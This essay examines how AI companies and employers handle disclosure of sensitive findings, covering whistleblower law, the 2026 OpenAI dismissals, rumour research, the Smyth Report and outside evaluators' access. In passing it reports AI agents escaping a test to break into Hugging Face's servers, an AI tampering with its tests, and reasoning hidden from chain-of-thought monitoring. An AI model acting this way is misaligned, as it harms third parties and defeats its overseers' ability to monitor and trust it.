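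If a confined AI worked out a nuclear weapon design from published physics, the Atomic Energy Act would appear to make the design a government secret immediately, though the law here is unsettled. The engineer who read it could be prosecuted for passing it on. No American law treats a software flaw or the design of a harmful protein in the same way. The Invention Secrecy Act lets the government forbid disclosure of a private person's invention, but officials usually learn of the invention from a patent application, and the engineer wouldn't file one for a security flaw.

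### What an employer may not silence

Employers can use confidentiality agreements to keep exploits and weapon designs secret, but they can also use them to hide dangers they created, so lawmakers protect some disclosures whatever the contract says. The Defend Trade Secrets Act, for example, gives immunity to a person who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law.

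Sayidali and colleagues point out that ordinary whistleblower laws gave little protection to the signers of the 2024 letter, because those laws cover illegal conduct and the risks the signers feared weren't illegal yet. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, covers some dangers that break no law. The EU AI Act relies on an existing directive that protects people who report breaches of EU law. The table compares these with the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill before the US Congress.

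| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act | US AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Protection for reports of AI Act breaches since August 2026 | Not passed |
| Who has protection | Employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, job applicants, former staff and others who learn of a breach through work | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
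| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | A breach of the AI Act | Security lapses that could let others steal AI technology, violations of federal law, and failure to respond to a specific danger |
| Whom they may tell | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and colleagues who can investigate or fix the problem | The employer or a public authority, and the public in limited cases | Federal authorities, Congress and managers |

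SB 53 sets a high bar for what counts as a catastrophic risk, such as the death or serious injury of more than 50 people in a single incident. It would probably not protect an engineer who reported the compression flaw, which is in someone else's software. It might protect one who reported that an AI had tampered with its tests while the company told customers the AI was safe, because SB 53 also prohibits materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the engineer would have to tell an official or someone inside the company. SB 53 does not protect someone who goes to a newspaper or warns a sister at a hospital.

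The European rules go further and let a person go public if they have already told the authorities and nobody has taken appropriate action, or if they have reasonable grounds to think there is an imminent danger to the public. An employer can't make anyone sign those rights away. But the rules don't protect people who reveal classified information. They also apply to breaches, so a danger that doesn't breach the AI Act may fall outside them.

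The American bill had not passed by 5 November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Chuck Grassley, the Republican senator who introduced it in May 2025, tried in late September to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Democrats have since won majorities in both houses, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Bills lapse when a new Congress begins in January, so if this one hasn't passed by then, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

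A right to report is also hard to enforce when the employer gives another reason for a dismissal. Sayidali and colleagues describe a safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues observe that almost nobody could prove retaliation in such a case.

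### The 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 September 2026, shortly before OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI had built the model with a new technique that improved its performance but meant it would reveal less of its thinking (*OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns*).

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this "chain of thought" to check whether a model is doing something it shouldn't. OpenAI's Astra model uses a technique called recurrent depth, which lets a model do some of that reasoning without putting it into words. Kahn (2026) reported in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* that several experts worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. OpenAI's researchers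 replied that the company had limited its use of the technique so that the model's reasoning stayed legible, and in doing so they confirmed to rivals that OpenAI used it.

The leaked fact was therefore both a trade secret and a reason to worry about safety, but an ordinary confidentiality agreement treats it only as a trade secret.

The fullest account of what happened next is a Wall Street Journal article, which Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Within weeks, OpenAI began investigating the leak. In September, its security staff called in several employees, including the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had turned on disappearing messages in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher outside the company. About a week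 later, OpenAI summoned the three to separate meetings at the same time and dismissed them. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives the date as 1 October.

All three had reasons to deal with outsiders or to worry about hidden reasoning. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigate, and assigned Korbak to work with it. METR hired Greenblatt to help read the agents' logs. Balesni was trying to get AI companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning nobody could read. Wang had signed a public call to slow AI development.

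OpenAI first said that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, but did not specify the information or how they had mishandled it. On 9 October, in a note reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, OpenAI's research leaders wrote that the investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described. They denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns. A spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. None of these statements includes an accusation that any of the three gave information to The Information.

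In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety advisers and overseers, the researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that they were not the source and don't know who was. They add that the article hurt their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. They told the Journal that they had never shared confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI or received a written explanation. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information.

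They say OpenAI gave them different reasons. Korbak says the company told him he had used unsanctioned channels to communicate with a third party. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports that he understood this to mean METR and said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni says he had permission to talk to Greenblatt and removed company secrets from the proposal he shared. Wang says OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She says she had been given access for recruiting, had asked OpenAI to remove it nearly a year earlier, and immediately reported opening a sensitive message by mistake. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, so its complaint against her is unclear.

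The public evidence can't settle who is right. Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed the three after an investigation, and Korbak confirms that he used Signal with Greenblatt. Nobody has published evidence that any of them passed on a secret. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't reveal without disclosing more, or the researchers may be right that it has none.

An outsider can infer little from the disappearing messages, because their value as evidence depends on how many innocent people use them. Suppose, for illustration, that investigators think there is a 10% chance that an employee is the leaker, and that 90% of leakers use disappearing messages. Finding the setting on raises that chance to only 14% if 60% of other employees use them too, but to 50% if just 10% do. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley, which would put OpenAI closer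 to the 60% case. An employer can still have a good reason to ban them for work, since it may later need to show what its staff told an outside investigator. But the messages could also have cleared the researchers, and now neither side can produce them.

Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. This is a secondhand report from someone in a dispute with the company, and nobody has measured how widespread the fear is. It is plausible, though, because employees who don't know what the three did wrong can't tell how to avoid it. Korbak had written publicly on 11 September that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and glad he was allowed to say so, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. Staff who remember that post may suspect it led to his dismissal three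 weeks later, even if the company's stated reasons are true.

Earlier, in April 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks, as Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported at the time. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

### Developments since October

On 29 October, 20 House Democrats wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* that they asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal, and gave him until 13 November to answer. They also asked Altman to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. Their letter cites a New York Times report that, months before the attack on Hugging Face, two employees had warned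 executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models in testing.

The members of Congress called the three "apparent whistleblowers", but that label doesn't fit either side's account very well. OpenAI says it dismissed them for mishandling information, and they say they disclosed nothing confidential. Whistleblower laws could still matter to them, because SB 53 also protects certain employees who raise concerns with their managers. Balesni says he discussed his proposal with a board member and a senior executive. But a court would have to decide whether his worry about hidden reasoning concerned a specific and substantial danger, and whether raising it contributed to his dismissal. SB 53 doesn't list METR, a private nonprofit, among the bodies that an employee may safely tell.

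On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations to assess its safety work from inside the company. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that all three dismissed researchers considered the access much narrower than Altman had promised in September. In an earlier post, quoted in The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, Wang worried that employees would be too afraid to tell auditors what was really going on. According to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), at least one of the new assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance.

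Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how its staff may work with outside safety organisations. The engineer's employer could do this in a page that names the outsiders each person may talk to, the subjects they may discuss and the apps they may use. On the same page, the employer should list the officials anyone may contact without permission, and promise a written reason to anyone it dismisses for breaking the rules. If an emergency forces staff to improvise, as the Hugging Face investigation did, a manager can record each exception the same day.

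## Weighing disclosure against mistaken understanding

With a page of rules like that, the engineer knows whom they may talk to. The employer still has to decide what to say to everyone else, including the hospital administrator and the engineer's sister. Some of them may end up believing something false whatever the employer says, even if it says nothing.

People may turn to rumour when they are told nothing, mistake a partial account for the whole story, or hear an accurate account after retelling has changed it. The insider who started the story may also have misread the AI. Publishing more helps against rumour but spreads an insider's mistake to more people, so an employer needs to know which problem it has.

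### Rumours that fill a silence

After Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the US government began censoring war news. Rumours spread that Japan had wiped out the fleet and captured Hawaii. The American psychologists Gordon Allport and Leo Postman discussed these rumours in *The Basic Psychology of Rumor*, a 1945 paper reprinted in Schramm's (1960) *The Process and Effects of Mass Communication*. They argued that a rumour circulates in proportion to the importance and ambiguity of its subject. In a later book, they wrote this as a product, R ~ i × a, so there is no rumour if either factor is zero. By this formula, people don't spread rumours about a mystery that affects nobody, or about an important matter when they already have the facts.

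Allport and Postman gathered some evidence about official denials almost by accident. On 20 February 1942, they asked roughly 200 college students whether the losses at Pearl Harbor were greater than the navy secretary, Frank Knox, had reported, and 68% said they were. Three days later, President Roosevelt denied the rumours in a radio speech, and on 25 February the psychologists put the same question to a similar group. About two-thirds of the students who had missed the speech still thought the losses were greater, compared with 44% of those who had heard or read it. The students had chosen whether to listen, so those who did may have trusted the president more to begin with.

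When an employer keeps quiet, people's guesses are unlikely to be flattering. Of 1,000 wartime rumours that researchers collected in 1942, 66% expressed hostility to some group, such as the army, an ally or a minority, 25% expressed fear, and only 2% were wishful. Allport and Postman thought people repeated such rumours partly because the rumours explained their anxiety and gave them someone to blame.

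Later tests support the general idea better than the exact formula. Schachter and Burdick (1955), in *A field experiment on rumor transmission and distortion*, planted a rumour about missing exam papers at a girls' school, where the principal then took pupils out of class without explanation. Confused pupils passed the rumour on far more, and speculated more, when the issue was important. In 1973, the psychologist Susan Anthony reported that a rumour spread further among anxious students than among calm ones. Ralph Rosnow's 1991 review of the research gave anxiety a larger role than Allport and Postman had, alongside uncertainty, how far people believe the rumour and how much the outcome affects them.

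People who work at a hospital will care about its safety whatever the employer does, but the employer can reduce the ambiguity. If the sister's colleagues ask whether an AI has broken into their systems, the employer can answer "no" without naming the library. It then has to be ready to answer that question every time, because people would take a later refusal as a yes.

### A partial account taken for the whole

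Allport and Postman counted the students who thought the losses were greater as believers in rumour, but those students were right. Knox had reported one battleship lost and another capsized. In December 1942, the navy announced that the attack had sunk or crippled five battleships and damaged three more. The government had a good reason not to tell Japan how badly the fleet was hurt, but it had let the public mistake a partial list for a nearly complete one. So some of the distrust Roosevelt was trying to overcome was justified.

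The hospital administrator made the same mistake as anyone who accepted Knox's list, because the words "routine maintenance" didn't suggest that the maintainers had left something out. If the maintainers had written that the new version fixed a security fault and that they would publish details in a month, they would have withheld almost as much, and the administrator would have known to hurry. But this would also have alerted attackers sooner. And readers who know that something is missing still have to guess how much, as they do with Anthropic's redactions of METR's report.

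### What survives retelling

Allport and Postman also studied how a story changes as it passes from person to person. Someone who could see a picture on a screen described it, with about twenty details, to a volunteer who couldn't. That volunteer repeated the description to a second, and so on through six or seven people. The experimenters asked everyone to be as accurate as possible. More than forty groups took part, including schoolchildren and police officers.

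Allport and Postman plotted the loss of detail in 11 of their experiments. About 70% of the details disappeared within five or six retellings, with the steepest drop at the start. The details that remained also changed. One picture showed a Red Cross truck carrying explosives, but people usually said it carried medical supplies. A volunteer who heard a muddled description of a subway scene decided there must have been an accident, and the next volunteers repeated this as fact. Another picture showed a white man holding a razor while arguing with a Black man. In more than half of the experiments with that picture, the Black man was holding the razor in the final version.

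Writers on psychology and law later misreported the razor finding itself. In the 1980s, the psychologists Molly Treadway and Michael McCloskey pointed out that many authors cited it as evidence that eyewitnesses misremember what they see, even though the volunteers who moved the razor had never seen the picture.

It's unclear how far these results apply outside the laboratory. The volunteers spoke in front of an audience, which roughly halved the detail they gave, and they couldn't ask each other questions. Allport and Postman expected most real rumours to change even more, because ordinary people have fears and grudges and no experimenter is checking their accuracy. But Schachter and Burdick found no sign that their planted rumour about missing exam papers had changed. Both may be right, because that rumour was easy to remember, while the laboratory volunteers had twenty details to keep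 track of. Allport and Postman also found that people usually repeat a short statement faithfully.

An employer that publishes twenty details should therefore expect only about six to reach someone five conversations away, and it can't choose which six. It would do better to write two or three sentences with the most important one first, since opening labels such as "this is a battle scene" tended to survive in the experiments. "A program that many organisations use needs an urgent update" is a good opening. "No hospital has been attacked" is riskier, because anyone who forgets the "no" will repeat the rumour. The employer can easily test a draft by having six colleagues pass it on by word of mouth and comparing the last version with the original.

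### Insiders who misread the AI

Careful wording doesn't help if the original report was wrong. In autumn 2021, Blake Lemoine, an engineer in Google's responsible AI group, began talking to LaMDA, an unreleased language model, to check whether it used discriminatory or hateful language. The conversations convinced him that it was sentient, meaning it could have feelings. He presented his case to managers in April 2022, and they rejected it. In June, Google put him on paid leave for breaking its confidentiality policy. The Washington Post reported his claim on 11 June, and he published a transcript online the same day. Google dismissed him in July.

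In the transcript, Lemoine told LaMDA he assumed it would like more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked whether this was true. LaMDA agreed. It also wrote that time with friends and family gave it joy, although it had no family. A model trained on human conversation would probably write such answers whether or not it felt anything, so they were weak evidence either way. When the Post's reporter asked LaMDA whether it thought of itself as a person, it said no. Lemoine told her she had never treated it like one.

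Lemoine was sincere and had spent months with LaMDA, which probably made his account more persuasive. He and a collaborator acknowledged that they had joined several conversations into one and edited their own questions for readability. Google replied that hundreds of its researchers and engineers had talked to the model and that it knew of nobody else who had made such claims. People outside the company couldn't try the model, so they had to choose between the edited transcript and Google's denial.

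Insiders can misread an AI's successes too. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the problems came from a website whose owner, Thomas Bloom, marks a problem as "open" when he personally doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had done a useful literature search, finding papers that Bloom had missed, but it had not solved the problems itself. OpenAI's staff deleted most of their posts about the claim.

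The compression flaw is easier to check because someone can run the exploit and see whether it works. No such test exists for a claim about what an AI feels or intends. Before such a claim leaves the confined setting, a colleague who hasn't heard the first insider's conclusion could repeat the conversation with neutral questions, then with questions that lead the other way. If the AI agrees with whatever the questioner suggests, its answers support neither conclusion.

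### The 722 manuscripts

A company can also spread false beliefs by publishing an AI's results before anyone has fully checked them. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results, from a model it had not yet made public. OpenAI said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it wanted to enable further progress in the field. It had posed roughly 4,000 problems to the model and published the results it judged significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

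Few of these proofs could help anyone do harm, so the main danger was that people would rely on false results. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data and warned that some of the proofs without a Lean version might contain errors.

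The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 more. Mistakes spread this way whenever results build on one another. Suppose, for illustration, that each manuscript has a 5% chance of containing a serious error of its own. If one manuscript relies on two others, the chance that at least one of the three contains such an error is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%.

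Reports differ even on who found the error. Infobae says that outside experts did, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays OpenAI's statement that it found the problems in an internal audit.

OpenAI consulted an independent group of mathematicians about how to publish the AI-generated mathematical results, and a hurried reader could easily mistake this for approval. The group stressed that its involvement did not validate the results, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*.

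OpenAI already knew how hard the checking would be. In February, it had tried First Proof, a set of ten research problems chosen by mathematicians, and its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems* reports that the company first claimed six solutions and then withdrew one. This time there were 722 manuscripts, and outsiders had to do much of the checking. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, went through thirty in his field. He thought seven were relevant, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

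Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the manuscripts to prove correct or fixable, but thinks some contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands. Without them, readers may mistake selected successes for the model's typical performance. Alex Townsend of Cornell University told Retraction Watch that OpenAI should have first announced the results that had Lean proofs. That order seems better, since it would have delayed the other results without hiding them permanently.

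A Lean proof can mislead too, if readers assume that it covers everything in the paper. In September, OpenAI published a claimed solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof didn't correspond to the written one, so the computer hadn't checked the argument that people were reading. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, so the result is probably correct.

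Later in October, OpenAI did almost the opposite when it announced that its model had proved the mathematical existence of Yang-Mills theory, which underlies modern particle physics, but withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists studied it. Critics complained that such secrecy makes needless errors more likely and may create an illusion of progress. At the same time, OpenAI announced a claimed disproof of a long-standing assumption about how fast computers can solve certain problems. According to Inc. Russia, the company immediately published the text of the disproof and a Lean version at the request of the specialists who were going to check it.

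Publishing the manuscripts at least gave every mathematician a chance to find the mistakes. When an announcement comes without a proof, people can repeat the claim but can't test it. If a committee needs time, the company could withhold the announcement as well.

### The comparison as a sum

To compare its options, the employer can put rough numbers on both dangers. For each thing it might say, it estimates:

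Expected cost = (chance of harmful disclosure × harm) + (chance of a false belief × cost of acting on it)

Expected harm is the average harm over many similar cases. All the numbers below are invented. Suppose that the maintainers haven't finished the fix, that attackers would do 100 units of harm if they learned about the flaw, and that people acting on a false belief would do 50. The employer could say nothing, publish an account without the library's name or the exploit, or publish everything.

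| Option | Chance of disclosure | Chance of a false belief | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0.2 | 0.6 | 20 + 30 = 50 |
| Redacted account | 0.3 | 0.2 | 30 + 10 = 40 |
| Full release | 1 | 0.05 | 100 + 2.5 = 102.5 |

Silence still risks disclosure because an insider may talk. The redacted account adds to that risk, since an attacker may work out the missing details, but it prevents so many false beliefs that it does less harm overall than silence. Full release is by far the worst option while the flaw has no fix.

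The result depends on how much harm a false belief would do. If that harm is *E*, the total harm is 20 + 0.6*E* with silence and 30 + 0.2*E* with the redacted account. The redacted account is better when 0.4*E* is more than 10, so when *E* exceeds 25. If *E* is below 25, the employer should keep quiet.

With the same probabilities, the choice depends only on the ratio between the two harms. If disclosure would do harm *H*, the redacted account beats silence when *E* is more than a quarter of *H*. Full release beats the redacted account when 0.15*E* is more than 0.7*H*, so *E* has to be more than about 4.7 times *H*. An unreleased test score that regulators need might meet that condition, but the design of a harmful protein almost certainly wouldn't.

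The employer should repeat the calculation when circumstances change. Once most users have installed the fix, disclosure might do only 5 units of harm. The expected harm is then 31 units for silence, 11.5 for the redacted account and 7.5 for full release, so the employer should publish everything. It should also check whether the 5% chance of a false belief after full release is realistic. That figure depends on somebody having verified what the employer is publishing, which wasn't true of many of OpenAI's manuscripts.

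### The Smyth Report

The US government faced a similar choice in 1945, on a far larger scale. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people at its peak. Most knew little beyond their own tasks, but thousands of scientists and engineers knew enough to reveal something dangerous. After the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August, people had questions for them. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had prepared for this in 1944 by commissioning a public account from Henry DeWolf Smyth, a physicist at Princeton. The government released it on 12 August, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki.

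Smyth described nuclear fission, the production of plutonium and the main ways of separating uranium. He left out the design of the bombs, including implosion, which uses explosives to compress plutonium. Groves's advisers checked the text against written rules. Broadly, these allowed Smyth to include a fact that helped people understand the project if competent scientists already knew it or could work it out, or if it had no real bearing on making a bomb.

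In his foreword, Groves wrote that the book contained all the scientific information the public could have for the time being, and that anyone who disclosed more without permission risked severe penalties. The scientists could now discuss anything in the book with students, reporters and relatives, and had a simple reason to say no more.

The invented numbers above rest on the assumption that a redacted account makes disclosure more likely than silence does. Groves expected the reverse, because without a common text thousands of people would each decide what was safe to say. If he was right, the account reduced both dangers and was better than silence, however little harm a false belief did. His argument was strong partly because the world already knew that the bomb worked, and it would be much weaker for a secret that nobody suspected.

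Some officials at the Atomic Energy Commission, which took over the programme in 1947, regarded the Smyth report as a serious breach of security. A foreign government could learn from it which methods had worked and avoid wasting years on the others. A Soviet publisher printed a Russian translation in 1946. Defenders replied that good physicists could have worked out most of it. Soviet spies had supplied far more detail, including on implosion, so it is very hard to tell how much difference the report made.

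One late cut probably did more harm than good. The first printing mentioned that the by-products of fission could "poison" a reactor, stopping the chain reaction. The Princeton University Press edition left this out, and Soviet readers who compared the two versions noticed the deletion, which drew their attention to the problem.

The report also misled people about the project itself, which it could do even if every sentence in it was true. Smyth wrote mostly about physics because much of it was already public, while the chemistry and engineering were still secret. The historian Rebecca Press Schwartz argues that this helped create the popular belief that physicists built the bomb, although most of the money and labour went into industrial plants.

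The engineer's employer could give its insiders a much shorter text on the day the maintainers release their fix. It might say that an AI found a serious fault in the library, that a new version repairs it and that the company will publish the technical details on a given date. The engineer could then warn the sister at the hospital in exactly those words. Before the employer hands out the text, someone who knows the subject should check what it overemphasises as well as what it gives away.

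### Who supplies the numbers

Rough estimates of the harms and probabilities are often enough for the sum, even though nobody knows the real values. If the employer thinks that a false belief would do between 40 and 200 units of harm, the redacted account is better than silence across the whole range, because it is better whenever that harm is above 25. The employer can also work out how wrong an estimate would have to be to change the decision. In the first example, the redacted account remains the better choice until its chance of disclosure rises from 0.3 to 0.4.

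This reply fails for the worst harms. Suppose disclosing a protein design would do 10,000 units of harm and a false belief about it would do 50. A redacted account that lowers the chance of a false belief from 0.6 to 0.2 prevents 20 units of expected harm. It is therefore worth publishing only if it raises the chance of disclosure by less than 0.2 percentage points, and nobody can estimate a probability that finely. An employer with such a secret would do better to follow a rule, such as publishing nothing that would help a specialist narrow the search.

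Another problem is that the employer makes the estimates and may benefit from secrecy. Suppose it adds 200 units to the harm of disclosure for its own embarrassment. The calculation then gives a harm of 90 for silence and 100 for the redacted account, which favors silence even though the risk to everyone else is the same. As in grading, the employer should leave embarrassment and lost sales out of the harm. This is difficult when one fact is both a trade secret and a safety concern, as with the press report on Astra's design. Someone with no stake in the product should make the estimates, or at least see them before the decision.

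A company may also gain from publishing too early. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) suggests that the manuscripts could strengthen the impression that OpenAI is close to building AI with human-level abilities, which might help the company before its planned stock market listing. That doesn't establish why OpenAI released them. But because a company may release good news too early and bad news too late, an outsider should check its estimates of both false belief and harm.

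The people who end up with false beliefs usually have no say in the decision. The hospital's patients would suffer much of the harm from a delayed update, but the employer decides how much weight to give it. Adding everyone's losses together makes this easy to overlook, because shifting harm from the company to the patients leaves the total unchanged. An employer can at least list each group's losses separately and reject an option that puts nearly all of them on people who don't know there is a risk.

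It should also refuse to lie, whatever the total. Claiming "routine maintenance" might produce a good total if attackers believed it, but the administrator would have good reason to doubt every later notice. It should use the total only to choose among truthful statements, including a plain refusal to comment.

The employer could still have someone represent the patients by telling one hospital's security officer about the flaw, under a confidentiality agreement, and asking how much harm a month's delay in updating would cause. At the illustrative rate of 1% a year, this additional person would have about a 0.25% chance of disclosing the flaw during the three months before a fix. In return, the employer would get an estimate from someone whose patients would suffer if it were wrong.

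## Letting outsiders check what is withheld

The hospital's security officer can estimate the harm a delay would cause, but has to take the employer's word for everything else, including how serious the flaw is and how many times the confined AI tampered with its tests. Customers and regulators are in the same position. The employer could publish all its records, including the exploit and its training methods, or let an evaluator read them and report which of the employer's claims they support.

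The evaluator's staff then become insiders too. At the illustrative rate of 1% per person, six of them knowing the employer's secrets for a year adds about a 6% chance of a disclosure. *How We Protect Confidential Information* (METR, 2026) describes sorting what METR learns into six levels of confidentiality, mainly to prevent leaks through conversation and computer systems. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys to publicly available AI models and later probed its public-facing systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. An employer can avoid depending on an evaluator's security by having the evaluator read the records on the employer's own machines.

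### Terms of an evaluator's agreement

Evaluators can test a model directly, read records about it or question the people who built it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) observe that evaluators often have little time and limited access to the model and to information about it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the word, so each evaluator has to negotiate its own access.

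An evaluator needs the logs of the AI's tests to check the claim about tampering, but doesn't need the exploit, and the employer can blank out the library's name. Who picks the logs matters more than what is blanked out, because an employer who picks them could leave out every run that shows tampering. If the AI tampered with 5 of 200 test runs, an evaluator who picks 40 runs at random has about a 68% chance of seeing at least one of the five.

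Interviews raise a similar problem. An engineer who saw the tampering may not mention it with a manager in the room, particularly after the dismissals at OpenAI. But the employer may fear that an engineer interviewed alone will give away a training method. The employer could let the evaluator interview staff alone and give both sides a written list of subjects to avoid. The evaluator could then publish a description of that list so that readers know which subjects the interviews did not cover.

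The agreement also has to specify who approves the report. If the employer's approval is required, the employer can stop publication or delay it until the findings no longer matter. It can still correct mistakes if it is only allowed to comment on a draft, and a deadline for comments prevents delay.

Even without a veto, an employer can remove most of a report's substance by redacting it. If the employer may remove anything that isn't already public, it can redact nearly everything the evaluator was invited to see. A narrower right, such as one to remove only "customer data", is fairly easy to police.

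The evaluator should therefore be free to say whether a redaction affected its findings. Suppose readers think that 30% of evaluators' reports have lost crucial evidence. If evaluators aren't allowed to say whether theirs did, readers have to assume a 30% chance of missing evidence in every report, including those that lost nothing. If every evaluator must always say whether redactions affected its findings, readers can give credit to a company that redacted lightly. The answer needn't reveal what the company removed, although a very specific one might.

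### The negotiations of October 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. But in October, Reuters cited two people familiar with the talks who said that both companies had been seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as recently as 5 October. One of them said that by 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

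The companies worried that evaluators working in their offices could carry trade secrets to a rival. One source said the measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once. Watching the evaluators would make private interviews difficult. A ban would do less harm to any single report, but fewer people could compare the companies' practices.

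Anthropic replied that Reuters' description did not fit all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had already worked with controlled their methods, criteria and conclusions, and chose what to publish. With new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. Reuters also saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing a company's confidential information without the company's consent.

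These replies contradict the sources less than they may seem to. A company that gives up approval of the text but decides what counts as confidential still has a good deal of control over what readers learn. It also decides whether to invite the evaluator back. Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence PBC and a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know they give something up for their privileged access.

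On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. More than 200 researchers had already signed a public letter from evaluators that also asked for protection from retaliation.

The next day, Anthropic announced three tiers of access, which Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes:

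| Tier | What the evaluator sees | Who decides on publication | Evaluator named in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | What it needs for a narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit |
| Second | More information | The evaluator, subject to redactions it may dispute in public | None |
| Third | Roughly what an employee sees | Much the same as the second tier | METR |

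Six METR employees got Anthropic laptops, office space and about the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessors. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture stayed off limits. Anthropic said it couldn't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but could require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly question the redactions as long as it doesn't reveal what they cover. Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which retells a TechCrunch article.

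Most of METR's rights under the third tier match what it had asked for the day before. The first tier is much weaker. SecureBio was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish afterwards. This is a reasonable way to build trust with a new partner, but it also gives SecureBio a reason to be agreeable.

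### What METR could say in earlier reviews

By then METR had been reading Anthropic's unpublished material for a year, on terms that varied between reviews. METR (2025) drew on internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees to review a pilot report on the risk of sabotage, in which a model secretly undermines the work it does. It tried to mark each conclusion that depended on evidence the public couldn't see. METR agreed with Anthropic's overall assessment of the risk, and most of the case for that assessment rested on material Anthropic published.

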